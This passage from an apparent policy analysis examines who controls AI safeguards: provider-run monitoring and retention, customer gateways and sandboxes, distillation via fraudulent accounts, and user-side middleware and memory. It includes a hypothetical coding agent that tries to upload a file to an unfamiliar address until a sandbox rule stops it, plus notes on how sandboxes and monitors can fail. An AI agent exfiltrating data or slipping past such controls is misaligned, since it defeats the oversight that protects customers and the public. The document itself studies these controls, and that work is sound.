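- **Safety Retention.** OpenAI keeps text that its classifiers flag, and its staff may read it. OpenAI reserves this for cases where it considers the step reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe harm.

In August, OpenAI wrote that its staff would hold no copy of the encryption keys for text it stored. The November description of Private Retention mentions encryption but not who holds the keys. Its exception for legally required review suggests that OpenAI may be able to read the text in some cases. Customers should settle both points in the contract.

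Both companies supply the detection rules and the software, and both receive a limited alert. Anthropic asks the customer to investigate and reply, while OpenAI describes the alert as a basis for its own enforcement. The difference may be small in practice, because Anthropic can also act against a customer.

Both systems also have a gap when the provider runs the agents. Anthropic's beta excludes its managed agents, and OpenAI's Agents API, which runs agents for customers, is not eligible for zero data retention. Tool calls from the Agents API can also bypass the customer's network, so customers have little control over the data or the agents' actions.

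According to Metz, OpenAI is also in the early stages of testing a more ambitious design called private inference, which would hide prompts and answers from the company even while the model processes them. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on privacy infrastructure, names appeals, security incidents and software updates among the remaining difficulties. Updates are a problem because new detection software may flag different behaviour, and a customer who has only the alerts would struggle to tell whether its traffic or the software had changed.

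### Compliance logs

Some interfaces let customers run their own detection on a provider's records. Anthropic's Compliance API, for example, supplies records of activity in Claude to the security tools a company already uses. A company could write a rule that alerts its security team when an employee changes a shared "skill", a packaged set of instructions that tells Claude how to do a task. Anthropic records the change, the company's tool retrieves the record and applies the rule, and a person decides whether to reverse the change.

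The customer writes the rule and decides how to respond to violations, but can detect them only after they happen. This still helps the customer find out who changed an agent's instructions before it began to misbehave.

A customer's checks depend on what the provider includes in the record. For the Claude Platform, which developers use to build their own applications, the Compliance API omits prompts and answers, so a company could not use it to find card numbers that an application had sent to Claude. To find them, the company would need a gateway or the application's own logs.

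Alerts from Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards can go into the same security tools. A company could then compare a Safety Case with its own gateway records and staff login system to help explain the warning. For example, it might find that requests under one employee's name came while she was on a flight.

### Sandboxes that customers run

A customer can also let a provider's model propose actions but carry them out on the customer's own machine. Suppose a coding agent proposes a command that uploads a file to an unfamiliar address. The agent software passes the command to the customer's sandbox, where a network rule permits connections only to the customer's code repository and one software registry. The command starts, but the connection fails, and the model receives an error message.

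The customer writes the rule, and the customer's own machine enforces it. The provider's software has no part in the decision and cannot override it. The rule does not depend on anyone recognising the command as malicious, so it would also stop a script that opened the connection halfway through. The outside system in Copilot Studio might miss such a script.

Providers support this to different degrees. Anthropic's command and file-editing tools work this way, and OpenAI's Agents API can. OpenAI's version of skills can run locally or in a container on OpenAI's servers. In the hosted form, the customer's files stay in the container until it expires or someone deletes it. Hosting is more convenient, but OpenAI then controls the machine, and the customer can apply only the limits OpenAI offers.

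A sandbox controls access to files, programs and connections, but it doesn't check the purpose of an action. If the payment system is on its list of permitted addresses, the sandbox will allow a refund even if it goes to the wrong person. The customer also has to configure the sandbox correctly, because one overlooked connection, like the one in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, can make it ineffective.

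Cloud hosts sell a version halfway between the two. In Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026), Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, describes Amazon's product, AgentCore, which can give an agent its own identity, restrict what it may access, apply policies to its actions and record what it does. The customer sets the policies, but Amazon runs the infrastructure, the agent software and the controls. Van der Hout argues that these customers still need a way to test whether the controls work. A company could do this by regularly giving an agent a harmless task that its policies forbid and checking that the controls block it.

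She also points out that large companies run agents on several clouds and platforms, each with separate controls, and that the industry has not fully solved how to govern them together. A company might need separate versions of a refund limit for Copilot Studio, AgentCore and an agent on its own machines, and would have to keep all three consistent when the limit changed.

### Which arrangements let a customer stop an action

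Outside enforcement means that the customer can stop an action that the provider's own systems would have allowed. The table applies that test.

| | Who writes the rules | Who detects | Who decides | Who holds the text | Can the customer's rule stop an action in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Studio's outside check | Customer or its vendor | Customer's chosen system | That system, if it answers within a second | Microsoft, with copies to the outside system | Yes, for tool calls |
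| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Anthropic | Anthropic's software, which the cloud host sometimes runs | Customer investigates; Anthropic can still enforce its policy | Customer | No |
| Private Safety Processing | OpenAI | OpenAI's software | OpenAI; customer can appeal | Customer, or OpenAI in encrypted form | No |
| Claude's Compliance API | Customer | Customer's security tools | Customer | Anthropic; customer receives activity records | No |
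| Customer-run sandbox | Customer | Customer's machine | Customer's machine | Customer holds the files; provider still receives the prompts | Yes |

Only the sandbox provides fully external enforcement, and it covers a narrow range of actions. Copilot Studio's check comes close because the customer makes the decision, but Microsoft's software still has to request that decision, wait for it and carry it out.

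Enterprise Frontier Safeguards and Private Safety Processing mainly move data. Anthropic's system also moves the first human review to the customer, which matters to a bank that is not allowed to show client records to outsiders. But both providers still decide what counts as misuse and run the software that looks for it, so neither system makes the customer's rules binding on the model or its agents. The Compliance API lets customers apply their own rules but gives them no way to block anything.

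A bank could reasonably use several of these at once. It might need Enterprise Frontier Safeguards to use Fable at all, while a sandbox confines its coding agents and a gateway enforces its refund limit.

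## Why providers accept or refuse outside enforcement

Customers who want outside enforcement ask providers for three different things, and providers have different reasons for accepting or refusing each. For example, a provider may welcome a bank's gateway but refuse to switch off its own filters for that bank.

| Request | Example | What it asks of the provider | Usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
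| Tolerate an added layer | A bank sends its calls to Claude through its own gateway | To keep answering | Yes, if the provider knows whose account it is |
| Build an interface for the layer | Copilot Studio consults a customer's system before an agent uses a tool | Engineering work and continuing support | Sometimes, if enough large customers want it |
| Give up the provider's own checks | A government wants its own view of lawful use to replace the provider's limits | Control over what people do with the model | Usually no |

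Anthropic temporarily offers zero data retention for its Fable models, but this concession covers only data. Anthropic still runs its own checks on all traffic and reserves the right to change or withdraw the offer. Partners it has approved can use the Mythos models with fewer restrictions than Fable has, but Anthropic decides which partners to trust, and their own software doesn't get the final say.

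### Why providers agree

The clearest reason for a provider to accept outside enforcement is sales. Anthropic says it already stored consumers' conversations, so its 30-day retention rule affected only organisations that had zero data retention. These organisations had to stay on older models to keep their privacy terms, which meant Anthropic was withholding its best products from the customers with the strictest rules.

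Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which leaves the stored record with the customer, removed much of that obstacle. Anthropic says it discussed the design with a quarter of the Fortune 100, the largest US companies by revenue. One customer says in the announcement that such safeguards let it use AI in "parts of the business that we wouldn't have been able to before". Anthropic chose which customers to quote, but the remark describes new business.

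A customer's checks can also reduce the provider's work and responsibility. With Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, for example, customers pay for the staff who investigate warnings. If a bank's investigators clear a suspicious case that later turns out to be an attack, the provider can point to their decision. OpenAI shares responsibility by contract. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) explains that the company typically relies on custom agreements with large partners to make sure they follow its terms and the integration is safe at scale.

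The customer also knows things that the provider doesn't. Suppose a provider's classifier flags commands that probe a bank's servers for weaknesses. The bank can check in a minute whether it hired a security firm to run that test. The provider would have to guess, and a wrong guess would either interrupt legitimate work or let an intruder continue. The same applies to refund limits, client confidentiality and most other rules specific to one business.

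Credibility is harder to measure. Eight members of an association of security chiefs at large US banks helped Anthropic define who would hold the data and keys, what automated review could access, and when a person could look. A bank can defend these conditions to its regulator more easily if it helped set them.

Meta went further when it set up its Oversight Board. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* notes that the board's decisions on individual cases bind Meta. In one case, Meta removed an anti-scam video from the Taiwanese authorities, then reversed its decision after the board overruled it. But the board's broader recommendations do not bind the company, and Meta is the only contributor to the trust that funds the board. A company can gain some credibility by giving up control of individual decisions while keeping control of the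 rules. Microsoft similarly lets a customer's system block a tool call but decides which calls that system can evaluate.

### Patterns that one customer cannot see

Providers have a much better argument for keeping their own checks than for refusing additional ones. Some misuse can be detected only by comparing many accounts, and a customer's governance layer handles only that customer's traffic.

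In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies of distillation, or training their own models on Claude's answers. Anthropic says they collected the answers through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

| Company | Exchanges | What it sought from Claude | How Anthropic linked the traffic to the company |
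|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and replies to political questions that would pass censorship | Request metadata that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, computer use and image analysis | Metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents and coordination of tools | Metadata, technical infrastructure, and timing that matched its public product plans |

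The totals average fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks. The wording of the prompts was little more revealing. Anthropic's sample prompt instructs Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning, and the company concedes that such a prompt may seem harmless by itself. The evidence was that variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent synchronized traffic.

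A company's gateway could log all of its own traffic and never detect copying spread across many other accounts. An intermediary that served many of those accounts could have detected it, but in this case the intermediaries helped the copiers. Anthropic says the copiers used proxy services that resell access to Claude, because it doesn't sell access in China. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests to hide it. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

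Speed mattered too. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If Anthropic had relied on monthly reports from intermediaries, the copying would have been well under way before a report arrived.

This account comes only from Anthropic, which competes with the three companies and uses the episode to argue for export controls on chips. Its post includes no data that would let an outsider check who was responsible. But the general problem exists regardless of who did the copying. A criminal could also divide a cyberattack into small requests and spread them over accounts at ten companies, and none of the ten gateways would receive enough of them to detect the attack.

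A provider therefore has good reason to keep monitoring, but that is no reason to object when a bank adds a gateway, because the provider still receives the bank's traffic. A provider is also not necessarily the best observer. Anthropic confirmed some of its findings with industry partners who had seen the same actors on their own platforms. A layer that covered several providers could catch an attacker who divides the work among them. Large routers already have part of this cross-provider view, but they also collect all their users' prompts, which creates privacy and security risks.

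Defences against copying could also affect honest gateways. Anthropic lists high volume, repetitive prompts and a narrow focus as signs of distillation. A gateway vendor that tests for hidden model changes by sending the same questions from hundreds of customers' accounts would produce traffic with some of these features. A few hundred questions a week from one company are unlikely to attract attention. A large vendor would be wise to tell the provider about its tests, though the provider could then recognise the test questions.

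### Who is behind a request

An intermediary also makes it harder for the provider to tell users apart. Suppose 2,000 employees use Claude through a gateway with one key, and one of them is writing malicious software. If the provider sees only the key, it can warn the company or cut off all 2,000 people.

A gateway can let a provider spot unusual activity and suspend a single user without learning that user's name. It hashes each employee's staff number with a secret key and sends the result as a user identifier. The same employee always gets the same identifier, and only the company can connect it to a name. The provider can follow one person's requests over time, so it learns a little more than it would from a shared API key, but far less than it would if everyone had a personal account.

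This works when the gateway's operator is honest. A dishonest reseller could give one customer a hundred identifiers, or a hundred customers the same one. It could also alter prompts and tool calls on the way, as some of the malicious routers did, so the provider would not know whether a harmful request came from the user. Technical rules for identifiers therefore can't replace checks on who runs the intermediary. After the distillation campaigns, Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, the routes people had most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts.

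Providers do work with intermediaries they have vetted. Anthropic says certain products built on Claude can offer zero data retention to their eligible business customers, under terms agreed with Anthropic. The important difference from the proxy networks is that Anthropic has a contract with these products' operators and can enforce it.

### Blame and lost customers

A user who gets a bad answer usually knows which model they used but not what the gateway did to the request. The gateway may have added confusing instructions, removed a detail the model needed, or blocked a harmless tool call halfway through a task. The user may conclude that the model has got worse.

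Providers are more concerned when misuse could cause serious harm. In its notice about Cursor, a coding tool that offers models from several developers, OpenAI wrote that it had "a new level of accountability" for how people used its model Astra. OpenAI expects others to hold it responsible even when its model runs inside another company's product. This gives it a reason to care how well an outside layer works, but can also give it a reason to want one. If a shop's gateway stops an agent from paying out a mistaken refund, it prevents a complaint about the model as well as a loss to the shop.

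Providers have a commercial reason to refuse outside enforcement, which they are less likely to advertise. With a gateway, a company can switch providers by changing a setting, when it might otherwise have to alter every application. It still has to retest its rules, but it can threaten to leave more believably when it negotiates prices.

*OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), by the market research firm IDC, interprets OpenAI's decision to leave Cursor partly as a competitive move. It argues that the withdrawal made access to models a way to compete and would push the market towards coding tools tied more closely to one developer's models. OpenAI's notice does not mention competition, so this motive is IDC's inference, but OpenAI does have a competitive incentive because it sells a rival tool, Codex.

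Providers can also make switching harder without banning gateways. Encrypted reasoning, stored conversations and provider-run tools all have legitimate uses, but a gateway can't transfer them to another provider in the middle of a task. A customer that wants to be able to switch providers has to do without some of these features or switch only between tasks.

### When acceptance pays

The reasons on both sides fit into one inequality. It is a simplification reasoned out from them and does not come from any provider's documents. A provider gains by accepting a request when

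$$S + B > C + H + W.$$

- $S$ is the profit the provider would lose by refusing, including any penalty for refusing.
- $B$ is the benefit of the customer's help, such as prevented failures and a better reputation.
- $C$ is the cost of building and supporting whatever the customer wants.
- $H$ is the expected extra loss from misuse, copying and faults that acceptance makes more likely.
- $W$ is the profit the provider expects to lose because customers can switch more easily.

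Whether a provider gains by agreeing depends on what the customer requests. As an invented example, suppose that a bank brings in $3 million of profit a year and will leave if the provider refuses, that easier switching costs the provider $0.5 million a year per bank, and that $B$ is zero. Tolerating the bank's gateway costs almost nothing, so the provider gains about $2.5 million a year by agreeing. An interface that costs $20 million a year is profitable only if more than eight such banks would otherwise leave. This may be why providers build interfaces for whole industries and seldom for one customer.

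Suppose the bank wants the provider to switch off its own checks, and that this adds a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of a $10 billion disaster. The expected loss is $10 million a year, more than three times what the provider earns from the bank. The provider should refuse even if it trusts the bank completely, because a thief could use the bank's key.

$H$ also grows as models become more capable, because the worst misuse becomes more damaging. Providers may therefore become less willing to give up their own checks, even as they build more interfaces for customers. Anthropic showed both tendencies in 2026, with its retention rule in June and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in September.

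The inequality predicts what a provider will do, which may differ from what is good for everyone else. It includes harm to the public only if that harm affects the provider, through lawsuits, fines, lost customers or its own moral concerns. A provider might reject a layer that would protect users well because the layer makes it easier for them to switch to a competitor, or accept a weak one because a large customer asked for it.

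### Limits on third-party clients

Providers have restricted some intermediaries for reasons that have little to do with governance. In January 2026 Anthropic began blocking outside coding tools, including OpenCode, that signed in with a customer's flat-rate Claude subscription. These tools had to use an API key instead, for which the customer pays by the token. A subscription has a fixed price up to a usage limit, so heavy automated use could easily cost Anthropic more than the customer paid.

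Company gateways normally use API keys, so the restriction did not affect them. It mattered more to people who wanted to put software of their choice between themselves and a model they already paid for. They could still do so, but it might cost them much more.

OpenAI said it would stop supplying models to Cursor, a larger intermediary, because it could not be confident that the tool's new owner, SpaceX, would keep to OpenAI's terms. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on August 14, 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it would cut off Cursor's access to its models on November 12 and provide no new ones in the meantime. Its contract allowed it to cancel within a limited period after a change of ownership. OpenAI wrote in the notice that Twitter, after Elon Musk bought it, had broken a contract with OpenAI, and that Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company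 xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. Twitter and xAI are now both part of SpaceX.

The cutoff never took effect because OpenAI extended access when the deadline arrived, then announced a new agreement on December 2. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the tool, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. The agreement adds protections for how SpaceX may use OpenAI's models and their outputs, and OpenAI says technical progress by the two teams made it possible.

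Neither company has explained those protections in detail, so it is hard to know what changed OpenAI's mind. The new safeguards may have reduced $H$ in the inequality, or OpenAI may have decided that $S$ was larger than it had thought. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats unconfirmed speculation by TechCrunch that OpenAI wanted more revenue before its stock market listing and did not want to lose a popular programming tool.

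Even under the original plan, developers could have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor with their own API keys, at standard prices. OpenAI was therefore willing to let the same software sit between its models and their users, as long as each user had an OpenAI account. It objected to supplying the models through a contract with SpaceX.

If a company hires a gateway vendor that resells model access under its own contract, a dispute or takeover can leave the company without a model. If the company has its own contract with the provider and its own keys, it can move to another gateway and keep the model. The vendor may still need to hold a copy of those keys, so the company should be able to revoke them quickly.

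### The Pentagon and "all lawful uses"

The US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War) wanted Anthropic to do more than accept its checks. It wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Anthropic wanted exceptions for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. It argued that current models were too unreliable for such weapons and that mass surveillance of Americans violated their fundamental rights.

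Refusing was expensive for Anthropic, which had a contract worth up to $200 million, according to Harris and Cho's briefing for Congress, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. On February 27, 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that he would have it designated a supply-chain risk. The designation let his department exclude Anthropic's products from its own systems and its contractors' work. Harris and Cho also report that public use of Claude surged after the dispute, so the refusal brought Anthropic some new customers too.

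OpenAI reached an agreement with the Department of War that kept the company's own limits. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI* lists three: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. In *Our agreement with the Department of War*, OpenAI says it retains "full discretion over our safety stack", meaning the technical checks around the model. It also says its models will run only in the cloud and that OpenAI staff with security clearances will stay involved.

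That discretion matters because the models run only in the cloud. If the department had a copy on its own machines or inside a drone, it could bypass OpenAI's classifiers. For this reason, OpenAI considers its limits more enforceable than those in earlier agreements, including Anthropic's original contract. It nevertheless opposed the designation of Anthropic.

How well OpenAI can enforce its limits remains uncertain. A request to summarise 10,000 intercepted messages may look the same whether foreign soldiers or American protesters wrote them. A classifier might not be able to tell the difference, although cleared staff could ask. OpenAI's public description of the contract doesn't cover what would happen if its staff and the department disagreed during an operation.

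Anthropic challenged its supply chain risk designation in two courts, under two different laws, and got opposite results. In August, a federal judge in California called the government's action "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the separate designation 2–1.

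The appeals court's reasoning bears on provider-run safeguards. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes two pieces of evidence: researchers at one agency had asked Claude questions that it would not answer, and Anthropic had objected that a possible operation would breach its terms of use. The department feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. The court found that fear reasonable and held that the law did not require hostile intent by Anthropic.

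Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), another law firm's analysis, adds that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate its government model after deployment. The court found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. The court also relied on the earlier refusals, although Anthropic had since resolved them.

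The same reasoning could apply to OpenAI, which trains and updates its models and runs checks that can refuse a request. OpenAI emphasises its control of the safeguards as a protection, but that control gives it the kind of influence that the court treated as a possible risk. However, the ruling concerned Anthropic's particular record, and the department has accepted OpenAI's arrangement, so there is no sign that it plans to exclude OpenAI.

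Seventeen former national security officials asked the court to reconsider. They warned that companies could not keep their safety commitments if any safeguard the department disliked might lead to a designation, as MeriTalk reports. The government opposed a rehearing on November 18. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably grant a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

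The department could not have settled the dispute with its own governance layer, because a layer can block requests but can't make a provider's model answer them. To get those requests answered, a customer needs another supplier or a model it runs itself. By May 1 the department had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies on its classified systems.

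## Layers chosen by individual users

Someone who uses a chatbot on a phone can't threaten to cancel a provider's contract, as a government department can, or route calls through a gateway, as a bank can. The provider usually makes both the app and the model, and the app sends each message straight to the provider's servers. The user can't change where the app sends messages and has no API key to give a gateway.

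Filtering chatbot text is harder on phones, because the operating system normally stops one app from reading another's text. According to a speaker's 2023 slides, hosted by CERN, apps also give a phone's maker more ways to exert control than web pages do, including limits on what software can access, contracts with developers and code reviews. Anyone who wants to sell a filter for chatbot apps therefore needs help from the chatbot's provider, the phone's maker or both.

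### Four places to attach a filter

| Tool | What it sees | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Local proxy with the user's own API key | Prompts, answers and tool calls from programs that use the proxy | Conversations in the provider's own app |
| Browser extension | Text on the chatbot's web page | Phone apps, and anything the page doesn't display |
| Separate client | Everything the user types into it and every answer it receives | Conversations in any other app |
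| Device-level parental tools | Which apps and sites a child opens, and for how long | Usually, what the child and the chatbot write |

**A local proxy** is a small gateway on the user's computer. With a coding agent, for example, it could remove a home address from a prompt or hold a command that deletes files. But it needs an API key, so the user pays by the token and loses the features of the consumer app. A skilled user could try to intercept the app's traffic by installing a new certificate on the device, but the app can refuse to connect if it doesn't recognise the certificate.

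**A browser extension** reads the page after the browser has decrypted it, so encryption doesn't block it. It can hide part of an answer or warn a user who is about to send a password. It can't see instructions or memories that the provider adds on its own servers, and it may stop working whenever the provider redesigns the page. The user also has to trust the developer with every conversation the extension can read.

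A filter that checks only answers can be very crude. *PerceptFence* (2026) describes such a filter for an assistant that watches a user's screen. The filter compares each answer with fixed strings and patterns before the user sees it. In tests with sensitive material, the filter blocked everything when used without the system's other controls, so it never produced the intended result.

**A separate client** replaces the provider's app and connects to the model through the API. It can apply rules to the whole conversation, keep the history on the user's machine and switch between models. It protects the user only when they use it instead of the official app.

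Parental controls on a phone typically let a parent block an app, set a daily time limit and approve downloads. A parent might learn that a child spent two hours with a chatbot, but not whether the conversation was about homework or self-harm. Finer control usually requires the chatbot's own settings, and the provider decides what a parent can change there.

### The middleware proposal

Social media users faced a similar problem before chatbots became popular. In 2020 a Stanford working group under the political scientist Francis Fukuyama proposed letting users choose third-party software, called "middleware", to rank, label or hide what a platform shows them. Fukuyama's reason, quoted in Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal*, was that big companies have "neither the capacity nor the legitimacy" to decide what information to amplify or suppress.

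Keller (2021), in *The Future of Platform Power*, imagines a user adding a news organisation's fact-checks to Google News, or browsing a version of Facebook that Disney has made suitable for children. Keller, a Stanford lawyer who once worked at Google, supports the idea. She notes that the First Amendment stops US lawmakers from ordering platforms to remove many kinds of harmful speech, whereas middleware leaves the choice to users. But she identifies four problems its supporters must solve.

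**Technical feasibility.** A small company may not be able to process a large platform's data. *Shaping the Future of Social Media with Middleware* (Hogg, DiResta and colleagues, 2024) estimates that people post perhaps 500 million items a day on X. A startup that wanted to replace X's ranking would have to copy and index them all, then choose among them in a fraction of a second. In *The Future of Platform Power* (2021), a reply to Keller and other critics, Fukuyama settles for a lighter form of middleware that adds labels to what the platform already shows, though mainly because he thinks nothing stronger is politically feasible. Hogg and colleagues suggest that a few shared services could index posts for many small providers. Middleware could also reorder each batch of posts before it reaches the user, as academic researchers already do without the platforms' permission.

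**Revenue.** Keller doubts that enough companies will offer middleware unless they can profit from it. Fukuyama's group wanted regulators to make platforms share their advertising revenue. Middleware companies could also charge subscriptions, but they would still depend on the platform for access. Block Party, which let Twitter users block harassers in bulk, offered free and paid versions but had to shut down after it lost access to Twitter's API.

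**The cost of curation.** Facebook employs tens of thousands of people to moderate posts, which no small provider could match. Keller suggests a shared database of basic facts, such as a translation of a viral song's lyrics, so that each provider only has to make its own judgement. She worries that the database would spread the big platforms' judgements and recreate the uniformity that middleware is meant to end. An earlier project, the Internet Content Rating Association, failed in the early 2000s partly because of the cost of curation. It was meant to let users choose web filters from organisations they trusted, such as a church, but the organisations never took part. Fukuyama would leave the filtering of pornography, graphic violence and incitement to the platforms.

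He also wondered whether AI could help small providers filter posts. Filtering one person's chatbot now costs very little. At $0.20 per million tokens, a guard model that reads 2,000 tokens for each of 50 exchanges a day would cost about $7 a year. But with a false-positive rate of 1%, it would wrongly flag about 180 exchanges a year, or one every two days. And if most filters used the same few guard models, they would tend to make the same mistakes, which is a new form of Keller's worry about uniformity.

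**Privacy.** A user can let a middleware provider read their own posts, but their friends have not agreed to let it read theirs. Fukuyama would not let middleware see friends' private posts. Keller replies that on Facebook this could leave middleware unable to see content from over 80% of users, and so with little to curate. Hogg and colleagues suggest running the middleware's code on the platform's servers, so its developers never receive the data. The platform would then have to build and pay for something like a specialised cloud service, which it is unlikely to do without a share of the revenue or a legal requirement.

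Since 2023 Bluesky, a social network with over 45 million users, has provided a practical test of middleware. Anyone can build a feed there and offer it to others, and people have made more than 100,000. Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, analysed 88,302 of these feeds and interviewed 24 people who build them and two who develop the tools. The feeds show that middleware can work on a platform that supports it, but most are simple. Earlier research they cite found that keyword matching was the dominant method, and that third-party tools such as SkyFeed hosted 85% of feeds in 2024. Feed builders lack the detailed data on users' behaviour that Bluesky has. They work unpaid and cover their own costs, so Keller's question about revenue remains open.

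### From social feeds to AI assistants

Hogg and colleagues think much of their argument may soon apply to AI agents that act for users. Two of Keller's problems become much smaller for an assistant's filter because it processes one person's conversations, and most of that text belongs to the user. The privacy problem returns if the assistant can read email, because other people wrote many of those messages.

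The comparison fails in an important way, because an assistant's answer doesn't exist until the model writes it. Posts in a feed already exist, so middleware with enough access can show a user something that the platform's ranking had buried. A filter can hide part of an assistant's answer, but it would have to ask another model to recover a fact that the first model left out or an answer that it refused to give.

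The need for middleware is also weaker for AI assistants than for social networks. People stay on a social network because their friends use it, but someone who dislikes one assistant's rules can often switch to another. Switching becomes harder once an assistant has stored a lot of information about its user.

Some researchers want to give users their own agent instead of a filter on someone else's. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, distinguish representatives, such as lawyers, who act for one side, from go-betweens, such as matchmakers, who deal with both. They expect large platforms' agents to be go-betweens with their own interests, and such an agent might steer a shopper towards sellers who pay the platform. An "agent advocate" would act only for its user and run on the user's hardware or in an encrypted private cloud. *Rise of the KnowMeBots*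 (2025) proposes that such an agent also question and contest decisions that institutions' AI systems make about its user, which might include refusing a loan.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge serious objections. Nobody yet knows how to ensure that an agent stays loyal to its user, and many people may prefer a platform's agent because it is more convenient. A company that builds advocates has the same profit motive as the platforms and could later change sides. Earlier attempts to decentralise the internet have often failed, but Kapoor and colleagues argue that agents have an advantage because they can combine feeds from several social networks without the networks' cooperation. They also call for public computing power, open-weight models and rules to stop platforms from blocking outside agents.

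But Keller describes how Power Ventures tried something similar without AI. It let users view several social networks in one place until a lawsuit from Facebook put it out of business. *Superplatforms are Strategically Compelled to Counteract AI Agents* (2025) argues that a user's permission alone does not give an agent an unrestricted right to use a platform. It also warns that an agent may become a new gatekeeper, since it decides which services to show its user and in what order.

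### Memory that the user keeps

Kapoor and colleagues expect memory to become a strong reason to stay with one company, because an assistant with years of history can serve its user much better than a new one. *Robust AI Personalization Controls* (Shah, South and colleagues, 2025) proposes moving that information out of the provider's control through a Human Context Protocol, a standard way for people to store their preferences and share them with different AI systems. Another version of the paper, *Robust AI Personalization Will Require a Human Context Protocol*, specifies that users would own the store, write their preferences in ordinary language, and could limit or withdraw each system's access.

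In the strictest form of this idea, the model is stateless, meaning that it keeps nothing between requests. Suppose a woman asks an assistant for a dinner recipe:

1. Software under her control searches her stored information, which includes a nut allergy and notes about her divorce.
2. It adds the allergy to the request and leaves out the divorce, because she allows cooking questions to use only information about her diet.
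3. The model answers using only what the request contains.
4. The software saves anything worth remembering in her own store.

A user who chooses her own layer can switch providers between questions without losing her history. The layer also protects the notes it withholds from a provider better than a privacy policy would, because the provider can't leak what it never received.

*Learning Context* (2025) applies a similar design to schools. AI tutors would use MCP to consult a student's record at the start of a session and add new evidence to it. They would receive a structured summary without needing direct access to the student's personal details. But a shared record can spread mistakes. If one tutor wrongly notes that a student can't do fractions, every later tutor may start from that error.

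User-held memory offers limited protection. If the woman asks how couples divide a pension, the question suggests a divorce. Her account, payment card or network address can link her requests to one another. Withdrawing access stops future sharing but doesn't delete what the provider has already received, and she can't check that the provider keeps nothing. Someone who breaks into her store could get her whole history at once.

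The idea is still at an early stage. Global Memory Workshop's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026) reports on a two-day meeting at Stanford in March 2026 and names Amazon's cloud division, the Gates Foundation and the Mozilla Foundation among the organisations involved. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Personal Portable Memory* describes continuing work on standards and sample software. Providers may also resist portable memory, as they may resist gateways, because it makes switching easier.

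### Rules that the same person can remove

A user who controls a layer can also switch it off, which is how a layer for preferences should work. *PILOT* (2025) presents a tool for social media feeds in which users can pause, edit or delete any of their rules, or restore an earlier set. When users ask for a change in ordinary language, the tool proposes new rules and adds them only if the users accept.

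Users rarely write their rules from scratch. *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* (2025) points out that in middleware, someone else defines the categories and thresholds, and users choose from the options they get. A parent who selects "no violence" may find that the filter also hides a history lesson about a war.

A rule that users set to restrain themselves has to be hard to remove on impulse. Suppose a man wants to stop talking to a companion chatbot after midnight. If he can turn the rule off with one tap, it is only a reminder. The layer could accept stricter settings immediately but wait 24 hours before relaxing them, or a friend could keep the password. These measures help him resist impulses, but they won't stop him if he is determined, because he could still open another chatbot on another device.

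A rule that users can remove does almost nothing to protect other people from them. Someone who wants a chatbot's help to stalk a former partner won't install a filter that prevents it. Such a rule isn't tamper-proof in Anderson's sense, because the person it controls also owns the layer. Hogg and colleagues describe the same limit on social media, where hiding abusive posts from their target does little good if everyone else can still see them. Kapoor and colleagues also concede that agent advocates don't prevent malicious use and may even encourage it.

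Fukuyama's division of labour therefore suits AI assistants as well. The provider, or a public authority overseeing it, has to remain responsible for the rules that protect other people, and users can add their own preferences. A user's layer, like a company's gateway, can't loosen the provider's rules.

A parent's rule for a child falls between these cases. The parent holds the password, so the child can't simply remove the rule, and it protects someone other than the person who wrote it. It still covers only the devices the parent controls. A child can use a friend's phone, or a chatbot inside a game the parent didn't think to block.

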